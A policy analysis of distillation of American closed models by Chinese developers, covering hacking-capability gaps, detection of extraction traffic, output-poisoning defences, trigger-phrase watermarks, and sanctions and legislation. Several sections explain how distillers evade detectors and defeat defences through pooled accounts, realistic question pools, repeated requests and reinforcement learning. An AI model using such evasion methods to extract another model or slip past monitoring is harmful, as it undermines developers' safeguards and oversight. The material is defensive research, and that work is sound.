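How much harm distillation adds depends on what Chinese open-weight models could do without it. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far such models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer in tests that require many steps against a simulated network.

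Suppose these models would trail by nine months without distillation and trail by six with it. Software companies and hospitals would then have six months instead of nine to fix the weaknesses a new model can find before anyone could download a model that finds them too. After the ninth month, distillation would make no difference. The harm would be whatever attackers achieved in the three months between, and it would recur with each new generation of models.

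Nobody knows how much rivals gain from distillation. The gap narrowed as the alleged campaigns grew, so distillation may have sped up the Chinese companies, but better research and more chips would also narrow it. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told Johnson that copying the behaviour of a model that has learned to reason through software weaknesses "also copies that analytical capability". DeepSeek's experiment with R1 supports his claim for mathematics, but no comparable public test shows how much hacking skill a student model acquires.

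Some harm doesn't depend on safeguards, because an army can have a model trained to do what it wants, whatever safeguards the original had. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's models. Going by Anthropic's February count, that system might have been almost as capable if DeepSeek had never used an American model's answers. Going by the July count, distillation could make a larger difference to whatever DeepSeek trains next.

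## How well technical safeguards work

Developers have four kinds of technical safeguard against distillation. They can look for suspicious accounts and traffic, hide the model's reasoning, alter its answers so that a model trained on them learns less, or add a watermark that later shows whether another model was trained on them. All four can have drawbacks for honest customers, which affects whether it is reasonable to expect developers to use them. Most published tests use small open-weight models and mathematics problems, and some of the results seem to contradict each other.

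### Finding distillers in the traffic

Anthropic said in February that it had built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and classifiers, which sort traffic into suspicious and ordinary. Among other things, they look for prompts meant to elicit reasoning traces. The company gave no error rates. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) gives outsiders more information, about a detector that uses only the text of customers' queries.

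Software first converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with a sample of ordinary past traffic, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the ordinary sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

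If the window contains ordinary traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If it contains hundreds of variations on one prompt, its queries resemble one another much more than they resemble ordinary traffic, and the result rises. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than 95 per cent of the values from comparing ordinary traffic with itself.

Across 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, the detector flagged only 0.3 per cent of windows of ordinary traffic and caught every window made up entirely of attack queries. When attack queries were a tenth of the window, it caught 93.7 per cent, and when they were a twentieth, it caught 59 per cent. In a test on five of the combinations, shrinking the window from 1,500 queries to 100 cut the catch rate for traffic with the smallest share of attack queries from 74.4 to 1.2 per cent.

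An industrial campaign may never send enough queries from one account to fill such a window. The figures in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba work out to an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. A developer would have to pool accounts, which mixes the distiller's queries with those of honest users unless the developer already knows which accounts belong together. Shared payment methods, synchronised timing and warnings from other companies can reveal this.

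The detector also needs a clean sample of ordinary traffic. When the researchers let attack queries make up 5 per cent of that sample, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7 per cent of honest windows and caught almost none of the windows that contained 5 per cent attack queries. At 1 per cent, its performance suffered much less. A developer that has unknowingly served distillers for months could therefore end up with a detector that treats distillation as normal.

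In October, some of the same researchers reported much less encouraging results after testing this detector and two older ones on batches of 50 queries (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*). The new detector and one of the older ones caught every batch from an attack that builds its questions from templates and follow-ups. But against an attack that draws its questions from a fixed pool, the new detector caught none of the 20 batches and the older ones caught one each.

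The batches were small, which made the test harder. But 80 per cent of the pool were questions that real people had asked chatbots, and if a distiller sends those, the text may contain no sign of distillation. The developer then has to rely on what it knows about the accounts.

Distillers who disguise their queries may end up with a worse model. In one of the June experiments, attackers chose queries that looked more like ordinary traffic, and the catch rate for the most diluted windows fell from 84 to 70 per cent. Their student model's accuracy also fell, from 76 to 67 per cent. The task, judging whether film reviews were positive, was simple, so the trade-off might be different for programming.

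### Eleven honest customers for every distiller

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers, because distillers are rare. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is used for distilling, and a detector catches 90 per cent of distilling accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would catch 90 of the 100 distilling accounts and flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, or about 11 for every distilling account it catches.

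The number of honest accounts flagged for each abusive one caught is f(1 − b)/(tb), where b is the share of accounts that are abusive, t is the share of abusive accounts that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. If one account in 1,000 is abusive and the detector catches 90 per cent of abusive accounts, cutting f from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the ratio from about 11 to about 1. Raising t to 100 per cent while f stays at 1 per cent lowers it only to about 10. When abuse is rare, reducing false alarms therefore improves the ratio much more than catching the last few abusive accounts.

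If the developer closed every flagged account, it would lose 999 honest customers to remove 90 abusive ones. It could instead use the flag to decide which accounts to check more closely. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 abusive accounts and about 10 honest ones would be flagged by both. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, since a customer's unusual habits may trigger both. Still, combining several modest signals can work much better than acting on just one.

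A filter that wrongly blocks a small share of requests can still affect a large share of customers. Anthropic says its October filter blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent and the errors fell at random, a customer who sent 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one blocked. In practice, the errors are probably more likely to affect customers whose work resembles distillation, such as researchers who ask a model thousands of similar questions to test it.

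### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic shows customers a summary instead of the full reasoning trace, which hides some of the model's reasoning steps from distillers. OpenAI does the same for some of its models, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026).

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared removing the reasoning from a model's output with other changes to that output. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang applied one defence at a time to these answers and trained a new copy of the student on each version. He assumed a naive distiller, who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back.

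The table shows five of his ten experiments. The last column shows the results of applying each defence to the teacher's own answers, to indicate what honest customers would get. Its figures are calculated from the percentage losses he reports.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
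| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that it doesn't work for programming because the code itself contains the solution's logic. He concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient, and that the one that works hurts customers as much as distillers.

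The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Jiang removed the reasoning after the teacher finished writing, so a correct final answer should have stayed correct. The fall from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent suggests that the removal often damaged the answer or made it unreadable to the scoring software. If so, the student also trained on damaged answers, and the experiment exaggerates both the protection and the teacher's loss of accuracy.

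When a commercial developer hides a model's reasoning trace, the model still reasons in full and its answers are no less accurate. But customers can no longer check how it reached those answers, which is a serious loss for an engineer looking for the mistake in a long calculation.

Summaries also leak some of the information they are meant to protect. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained student models on the summaries that commercial models provide and found that the students still gained nontrivial ability. Hiding reasoning is better supported by evidence than most changes to the answers, but it only reduces what a distiller can learn.

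### Making answers worse to learn from

Output-level defences change a model's answers to make them less useful as training data. Ideally, the answers would be useless for training a student model without customers noticing any difference. Researchers have tried several ways to get close to this.

Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the teacher samples each token. The developer doesn't know what student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. For each possible next token v, it estimates u(v), how much that token would help the stand-in learn. It then replaces the teacher's probability q(v) with one proportional to q(v) × e^(−λu(v)). Nothing changes at λ = 0, but as λ grows, the teacher becomes less likely to produce tokens that would help a student.

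Estimating u(v) this way takes a lot of computing. Allouah and colleagues propose an estimate that takes less, log q(v) − log p(v), where p(v) is the small stand-in model's probability for the token. This is large when the teacher gives the token a much higher probability than the stand-in does, which is probably where a student model can learn from the teacher. Putting it into the formula gives a probability proportional to q(v)^(1−λ) × p(v)^λ, a blend of the two models that they call Product-of-Experts.

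Suppose a calculation has only two possible next steps. The teacher gives the correct one a probability of 90 per cent, and the small model gives it 30 per cent. With λ = 0.65, the value in the researchers' main test on arithmetic word problems, the blend gives the correct step about 55 per cent. The distiller gets worse training data, but honest customers also get a model that is less likely to choose the correct step.

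DOGe, another method from 2025, retrains the teacher's last layer so that a stand-in student learns badly from its answers. The developer can't adjust its strength without retraining, according to Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They let the teacher write its trace normally, then have a second model rewrite it before anyone sees it. They instruct the second model to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the trace less useful for training. In the best version, another model repeatedly revises those instructions based on how badly stand-in students perform after training on the rewritten traces.

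Ma and colleagues report far stronger protection than Jiang found. Their teacher had 7 billion parameters and their students had 1 to 3 billion. Rewriting cut student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, to below 20 per cent on both GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and MATH (competition problems). It reduced student accuracy more than antidistillation sampling or DOGe did, and the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on MATH.

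That rise occurred because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, is much bigger than the teacher and corrected its mistakes. This limits how far the result applies, because a leading developer protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting. It would have to use the same model again, roughly doubling the work for each answer, or a weaker one that might introduce errors.

### Why the experiments disagree

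Jiang and Ma both used a second model to rewrite the teacher's output, Jiang to paraphrase it and Ma to make it less useful for training a student. Unsurprisingly, a student can learn equally well from a faithful paraphrase. Jiang didn't test antidistillation sampling, so his general conclusion covers only the simpler defences.

The students also had different amounts to learn. Jiang's student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already good at mathematics. Alibaba reports that it scores 75.5 per cent on the full MATH test, higher than the 67.8 per cent it scored on Jiang's 500-question version after undefended distillation. Scoring methods vary, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the student may have gained nothing in mathematics from this teacher, in which case there would be no gain for a defence to remove.

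The October benchmark by Liu and colleagues compared three of the stronger defences on the same tests. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the distiller had 1,000 queries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each defence changed the student's average accuracy over six tests under three distillation methods.

| Defence | Imitating answers to a fixed pool of questions | Imitating answers to templated and follow-up questions | Learning to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's own |
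|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

All three did poorly on this benchmark, but it was poorly suited to showing a large effect. Trace rewriting lowered the student's score by less than one point, whereas it had cut accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent in Ma's experiments. Most of the benchmark's training questions were general requests to a chatbot, and five of its six tests were multiple choice. Ma's students, by contrast, trained on mathematical reasoning and were tested on mathematics.

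Distillation may also have improved the students very little, leaving the defences little to prevent. In a companion test with Llama models, students that imitated 100 of the teacher's answers averaged 60.7 per cent, and those that imitated 10,000 averaged 60.5 per cent, so most of the score must have come from what the students already knew. The benchmark shows that the defences don't reliably weaken a student across different ways of distilling, but not that they would fail where distillation improves the student a lot.

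### Distillers who respond to the defence

The remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about the distiller. Most papers test a defence against a passive distiller, who trains on the answers without changing them. A company with a research staff would look at the answers, notice that something was wrong and adjust.

Allouah and colleagues compared a passive distiller with one who adapted the training but collected no extra data. They used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher as Ma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The table gives their results for GSM8K.

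| Defence | Teacher accuracy | Student, passive distiller | Student, adaptive distiller | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling seems worthwhile against a passive distiller, because the teacher loses 5 points and the student loses 23. If the distiller adapts, the student loses only about 5 points, roughly the same as the teacher, and the developer needs almost three times as long to generate each answer. Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound, because they allowed only one simple kind of adaptation.

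These safeguards can also make a model's reasoning harder for customers to read. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how easily a reader could check each step of the reasoning, and antidistillation sampling scored worse than Product-of-Experts. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling sometimes made the teacher switch to another language partway through answering an English question. Allouah and colleagues also found that trace rewriting can significantly reduce the quality of the traces, even though Ma's version kept the answers correct.

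Libon and colleagues explain why a single number can't describe how well a defence works. They define an opponent by how many requests it can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets a customer do. Researchers usually assume one request per prompt and the simplest possible API. Under those assumptions, antidistillation sampling cut the student's accuracy by around 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent.

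Libon and colleagues then tested the same defence under different assumptions. With at least two requests allowed per prompt, the student recovered almost all its accuracy at the three weakest settings they tested. When they also changed one feature of the interface and allowed enough requests, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at every setting that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate. They warn that a developer or regulator who relies on the original test could have a false sense of security.

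A stronger defence produces more wrong answers, so an honest customer has to ask more often to get a right one. There is little reason to assume a distiller would be less persistent.

Some defences have survived attempts to undo them. Ma and colleagues tried two kinds of adaptive training against trace rewriting, and both made the student model worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of the traces and reports that paraphrasing them did not restore the student's accuracy on GSM8K. But the defenders chose these attacks themselves, and antidistillation sampling also looked strong until other researchers tested it.

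The student models in most of these studies were trained only by supervised fine-tuning, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, whereas real developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that this additional training easily defeats the defenses.

### Watermarks that appear in the student

A watermark hides a pattern in a model's answers. A model trained on those answers picks up the pattern, so the original developer can later test a suspect model for it. This doesn't prevent distillation, but it could give outsiders better evidence of who distilled what.

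Many watermarks are statistical. The developer uses a secret key to make its model slightly favour certain tokens, then checks whether the student favours them too. Ma and colleagues instead had their rewriting model plant a secret association between a trigger phrase and a target phrase in 10 per cent of the traces. To test a suspected student, the developer prompts it with the trigger and checks whether the target appears.

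The researchers ran 100 trials on each of three student models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each trial used either 5 or 20 test prompts. With 20 prompts, they detected the watermark in at least 99 per cent of trials on every student. With 5 prompts, detection fell to 55 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama but stayed at 98 per cent or more for the other two. The false-alarm rate on models that had not been trained on watermarked traces was zero, except for 2 per cent on the largest model with 20 prompts.

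Ma and colleagues ran the same trials on four older watermarks. The best of them, which inserts a target message directly into the text, did equally well with 20 prompts on two of the three students, but they detected it in only 52 per cent of trials on the third. The others did much worse. One was detected in nearly every distilled student, but it also gave false alarms in 76 to 100 per cent of trials on models that had not been distilled from the teacher. GINSEW, a statistical watermark, was detected in at most 8 per cent of trials on distilled students, and with 20 prompts it gave false alarms in 7 to 16 per cent of trials on the other models. It also cut the teacher's accuracy from 89 to 69 per cent.

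Liu and colleagues' October benchmark confirms that statistical watermarks are unreliable after distillation. They tested GINSEW and two other watermarks on student models trained with and without watermarked answers, and usually found little difference between the two groups. In one case, a developer relying on the detector for a watermark called Radioactivity would have made a confident false accusation, because the detector put the odds that the pattern was a coincidence at about 3 in 100 million for a student that had never seen a watermarked answer.

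The benchmark did not test Ma's trigger watermark, so the two papers don't conflict. A trigger is a better idea in principle, because an innocent model is very unlikely to produce an arbitrary target phrase. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of removing the watermark. It stayed detectable each time, and the student model got worse at mathematics. Their 100 trials reused the same few models with different prompts, so the results are good evidence about those models, but a developer planning to publicly accuse a competitor would want tests on many unrelated ones.

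Another approach is to test whether a suspect model answers a set of questions the way the teacher does, which doesn't require changing the teacher's answers. The benchmark tested one such method, DuFFin, on three distilled students and four unrelated models. In 12 pairings of a student with an unrelated model, DuFFin scored the student higher only twice, whereas random guessing would have been right about six times.

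Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model had trained on the teacher model's answers, not whether the model's developer had used fake accounts, bought conversation logs or collected answers that customers had posted online. The watermark would also end up in the models of customers who distil with permission, and planting odd associations in their training data harms them, though probably only slightly.

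### From small students to industrial campaigns

The experiments are tiny compared with the alleged campaigns. Their student models have at most 8 billion parameters, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The largest training sets contain 10,000 answers, while Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges over three months to Moonshot. Ma and colleagues found that rewritten traces harmed stronger student models more, which would help developers if the trend held at larger sizes. But they tested only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so the result is very weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

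The experiments also mostly test the wrong skills. Anthropic said the February campaigns mainly targeted programming, software tool use and multi-step reasoning, but most of the defences above have been tested on mathematics problems with a single correct answer. In Jiang's experiments, no defence reduced the student's programming score by more than 3 per cent, although his test used short, self-contained problems on which the student was already scoring over 90 per cent. Nobody has published a comparable test on long programming tasks, where the student may learn from which files the teacher opens and which commands it runs. A developer can't easily disguise those actions without breaking the product.

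Ma and colleagues assume that the distiller copies a single teacher, but the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot used 18 American models. If one developer spoiled its answers, those answers would be only part of the training data, and the distiller could compare them with the other models' answers. Protection that looks strong with one teacher could therefore be much weaker when other developers leave their answers unchanged.

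In other ways, real developers are better off than the researchers. Liu and colleagues' detector uses only the text of queries, while a developer also has payment details, network addresses, timing and account history. Developers can also combine several safeguards, change them without notice and make distillers pay for each failed attempt. Most of the experiments test one safeguard at a time, so they could underestimate what a well-designed combination would achieve.

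Some output-level defences are already in use, but outsiders know little about their effect. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as evidence that Anthropic secretly added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions. Presumably the aim was to spoil the transcripts as training data. No public test shows whether this harmed any distiller's model or how often it disrupted honest customers' sessions.

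The main figure from a real service is Anthropic's claim in October that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. Even if that is right, a distiller that chose its remaining queries carefully could lose far less than 99 per cent of the benefit. A 99 per cent cut in the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small models. However, not every exchange is a usable example, and a company training a much larger model might need more.

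Developers don't know how many distillation campaigns they miss, because they can count only the ones they find. They could estimate the share they miss by having testers run mock campaigns, without warning the staff who watch for them, and counting how many get through. The same test could measure how many honest accounts the staff flag by mistake. Anthropic's February post reports neither figure.

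## What cloud hosts, resellers and governments can do

A developer can miss a distillation campaign because its detector failed or because the traffic never reached its computers. A prompt for Claude or GPT may pass through a cloud company, a routing service or a reseller, and each may know something about the customer that the developer doesn't.

In its June report, CNAS examined how much of the four kinds of evidence (prompts, identity, network origin and behaviour over time) each party along this route can see, and what reason each has to act.

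| Party | What it can see | Its reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own API | All four kinds | Strong, because copying helps its competitors |
| Cloud host | All four kinds, for the models it runs | Mixed, because it also sells rival models and promises customers privacy |
| Commercial routing service | Who its customers are and what they send through it | Weak, because it earns more from more requests |
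| Self-hosted routing software | Only the user, who may be the distiller, sees anything | None |
| Proxy reseller | Anything from very little to prompts, identity and origin | None, because its customers pay for concealment |

### One request through Amazon

Suppose a company in Singapore sends a prompt to Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon checks the company's account, runs the prompt through a copy of Claude on its own machines, returns the answer and bills the company. Amazon can see the company's payment method, its network address, the prompt and how often it sends similar prompts.

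Anthropic may see none of this. Amazon's privacy promise covers the prompts and answers, and CNAS says developers may have little or no view of the other evidence. Anthropic presumably learns how much Claude usage Amazon has sold in total, but it can't tell from that total whether one customer sent thousands of variations of the same prompt.

A distiller can also spread a campaign over several hosts. CNAS gives the example of GPT-5.5, which customers can reach through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon. Splitting a campaign evenly between two equally busy hosts would roughly halve its share of the traffic at each, making the campaign harder for a query detector to notice.

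Amazon, Microsoft and Google could look for distillers on their own clouds, but they have less incentive than developers do. CNAS points out that they also host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so if distillation improves those models, the hosts have a better product to sell. However, Google develops Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI, so distillation would also harm their interests.

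Even a host that wants to stop distillation may struggle to do so, because its privacy promises can limit what its staff may do with customers' data, and the evidence may be scattered among its security, trust and safety, and sales teams. CNAS adds that contracts between hosts and developers can leave it unclear who is supposed to stop a campaign. The developer could supply detection software for the host to run on its own machines. If Anthropic did this for Amazon, for example, Amazon could close suspicious accounts itself without Anthropic ever seeing a customer's prompts.

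### Routing services and a market in access

A commercial routing service such as OpenRouter lets programmers reach many companies' models through one account. They use it to compare prices, or to keep working when one provider has an outage. When OpenRouter forwards requests under its own name and from its own network, the model's host sees OpenRouter instead of the customer. OpenRouter knows who the customer is but has no obligation to tell anyone.

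OpenRouter offers a setting that sends requests only to models whose developers allow distillation. Customers have to switch it on, so it helps honest researchers comply but doesn't stop anyone else. Developers could demand more from routing services, which would have little to sell without the leading models.

Self-hosted routing software, such as the open-source LiteLLM, does the same job on the user's own computer. No company is involved that could check customers or answer questions about them, though the software doesn't by itself hide the user's identity. Regulating the software would be futile, since anyone can set up another copy.

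Proxy resellers exist because many people in China want American models that they can't buy directly. Most of this demand may have nothing to do with distillation, since programmers want help with code and other customers want translations or drafts. CNAS found resellers advertising on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese shopping platforms, where the leading seller of Claude access had recorded more than 50,000 transactions. Much of the trade's infrastructure appears to be in Hong Kong and Singapore.

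These ordinary customers help pay the resellers' costs, and their requests make the distillers' harder to spot. Anthropic's refusal to sell in China therefore helps sustain the market that distillers use. Selling there openly would shrink that market but also give Chinese developers an easier way to buy answers in bulk.

Governments can make the trade more expensive. CNAS wants the US Treasury to warn banks about payments to resellers, and the State Department to press the governments of the places where resellers operate. Singapore might cooperate, but Hong Kong is much less likely to act against companies that serve mainland customers. Resellers can also close and reopen under new names.

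A reseller can't hide the prompt from whoever runs the model, because the model needs it to answer. The developer or cloud host therefore always has at least that evidence, even if everything it knows about the customer is false.

### Why companies share so little

Each company sees only part of a distillation campaign, so companies would catch more by sharing what they know. Privacy promises are one obstacle, but they matter to customers. A hospital, for example, may choose a cloud host because the host won't pass its prompts to anyone else.

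Antitrust law is another obstacle to sharing information, because competitors who do so may be suspected of coordinating their business. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that courts would probably allow companies to share narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network. But courts would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition case by case, so cautious company lawyers slow the sharing down.

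Companies also worried that sharing information on hackers would break antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing should not raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress created an exemption for it. When Sokhansanj wrote in July, the exemption was due to expire on 30 September 2026. CNAS doubts that it covers distillation, because distillers misuse a commercial service and don't need malware or a network break-in.

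The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what providers may disclose about their customers. Its strictest limits apply to the contents of communications, which would include prompts and answers. A provider may disclose contents to protect its own "rights or property", but CNAS says it is unsettled whether an industry-wide exchange would qualify. The Act restricts giving other records to the government but generally lets a provider give them to another company. Under the Act, a provider can therefore more easily tell a competitor that 40 accounts use one payment card than show it the prompts those accounts sent.

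CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt will calculate the same code, so they can find the match without showing each other the prompt. Social media companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist videos. However, changing one word normally changes the whole code, and distillers send many variations of a prompt. Companies would need hashes that are similar for similar texts, and these can reveal more about what a customer wrote.

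As of April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently started exchanging information to detect adversarial distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Some of this coordination has gone through the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from the same month that antitrust uncertainty was limiting the exchange, and little is publicly known about which records the members share. xAI was not a member as of June, although the three US agencies later named its Grok among the models that Chinese companies had distilled. A distiller that the members had identified could have moved to Grok without the Forum warning xAI.

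On 23 July two senators introduced a bill to help AI companies work together against model theft and distillation, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). A developer may know that 500 accounts behave alike but not who controls them, so CNAS wants the National Security Agency to provide that information where it can.

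### What prosecutors could charge

Distillers may commit crimes when getting access to a model, even though training on its answers is not itself a crime. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that selling them may also be a crime.

The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to apply. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Act by searching a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. Sokhansanj concludes that a customer who only breaks a developer's terms generally does not violate the Act either. This may change if the developer closes the customer's account and the customer returns under a false name.

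A developer's own safeguards therefore affect what the government can do. Prosecutors have a much better case if the developer closes suspicious accounts and keeps records of the same customer coming back. If it never closes those accounts, they may have little more than a breach of contract.

Trade secret law is less promising because anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj accepts that hidden reasoning traces would be different but sees no evidence that distillers are obtaining them in full. Google and Anthropic have reported attempts to extract such traces, so this exception could matter if an attempt succeeded.

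The suspects are usually abroad, whatever the charge. Microsoft named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom in its case over stolen access to OpenAI's models. American prosecutors could ask Britain to extradite a suspect, but could expect little help from Iran.

### Blacklists and sanctions

Companies need a licence to send controlled American technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. CNAS wants to add resellers to the list, but warns that the department doesn't treat cloud computing or answers from an API as controlled items. An American host might therefore still be allowed to answer a listed company's prompts, though it would have to screen its customers more carefully and might worry about its reputation.

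The president has broader powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. CNAS proposes using them in stages. The government would first freeze the American assets of resellers involved in documented campaigns and forbid American companies to provide AI services to the Chinese developers behind those campaigns. If the distillation continued, the government would freeze those developers' assets as well.

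Like Anthropic's own ban on Chinese customers, the ban on services would be hard to enforce, because a host can't refuse to serve Alibaba if it doesn't know Alibaba is behind an account. Asset freezes don't depend on recognising the customer, so they are a more credible threat, particularly to a company with as much international business as Alibaba. They would also be more disruptive. Just Security notes that they would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

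IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends considering the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 as another basis for sanctions. That law targets the theft of trade secrets, so it would be a weak basis if Sokhansanj is right that ordinary answers are not secrets.

### The bill to punish copiers

The main proposal in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week later.

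As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold the accounts that made them possible. The department would publish the names of the attackers on a website. A government committee would then vote on whether to add entities to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets. Just Security defends that discretion because the United States can offer to hold back sanctions if a company stops.

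A model extraction attack means taking a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have circumvented access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically prohibit using the answers this way. Officials could infer the purpose from the queries' volume and pattern, or from how closely their timing matched another model's development.

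The definition also covers customers who don't hide their identity, because breaking the terms is enough to meet it. If a French start-up opened an OpenAI account under its real name and trained a competing model on GPT's answers, the bill as introduced, read literally, would let the State Department put the start-up on the same public list as companies that used thousands of fake accounts. An American start-up that did the same would not qualify, because the bill applies only to foreigners.

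Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but wants changes to protect legitimate research. 何 (2026) reports similar objections in a Taiwanese news article, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Critics say terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. These critics would allow sanctions only for cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would spare the French start-up.

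They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for every company it names. The bill as introduced would forbid the State Department to publish developers' confidential information without their permission, so a company might be listed without seeing the logs behind the accusation. The errors in the agencies' September list of distilled models suggest this is a serious concern. However, Just Security argues that regular government assessments would produce a better record than the current one, which relies heavily on what the targeted developers choose to disclose.

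The bill's practical effect might be modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that agencies would need the equivalent of five more full-time employees and $35 million up to 2031. The office expects the new export controls and sanctions to affect very few additional people and companies. As introduced, the bill would not require developers to improve their safeguards or share information with the government.

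The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Just Security had suggested that Congress might instead add the bill to the defence bill it has to pass each year.

There is no public sign that this has happened. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and the technology provisions described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* don't concern distillation. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include three other bills in the final version, on sales of AI chips to China, chipmaking equipment, and tracking chips after export. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so a distillation provision remained possible.

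Other members of Congress have introduced competing bills. The BLADE Act, a Senate bill from August, also aims to deter foreign distillers, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026). A House bill of 22 October would have a government standards body work with industry to define a distillation attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a definition six months earlier.

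### A rule about chips

A Commerce Department rule on "remote access" took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule governs remote use of advanced chips but doesn't stop anyone from sending queries to a model.

Chinese companies can't freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they have been able to rent them abroad. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. National Law Review (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export law. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

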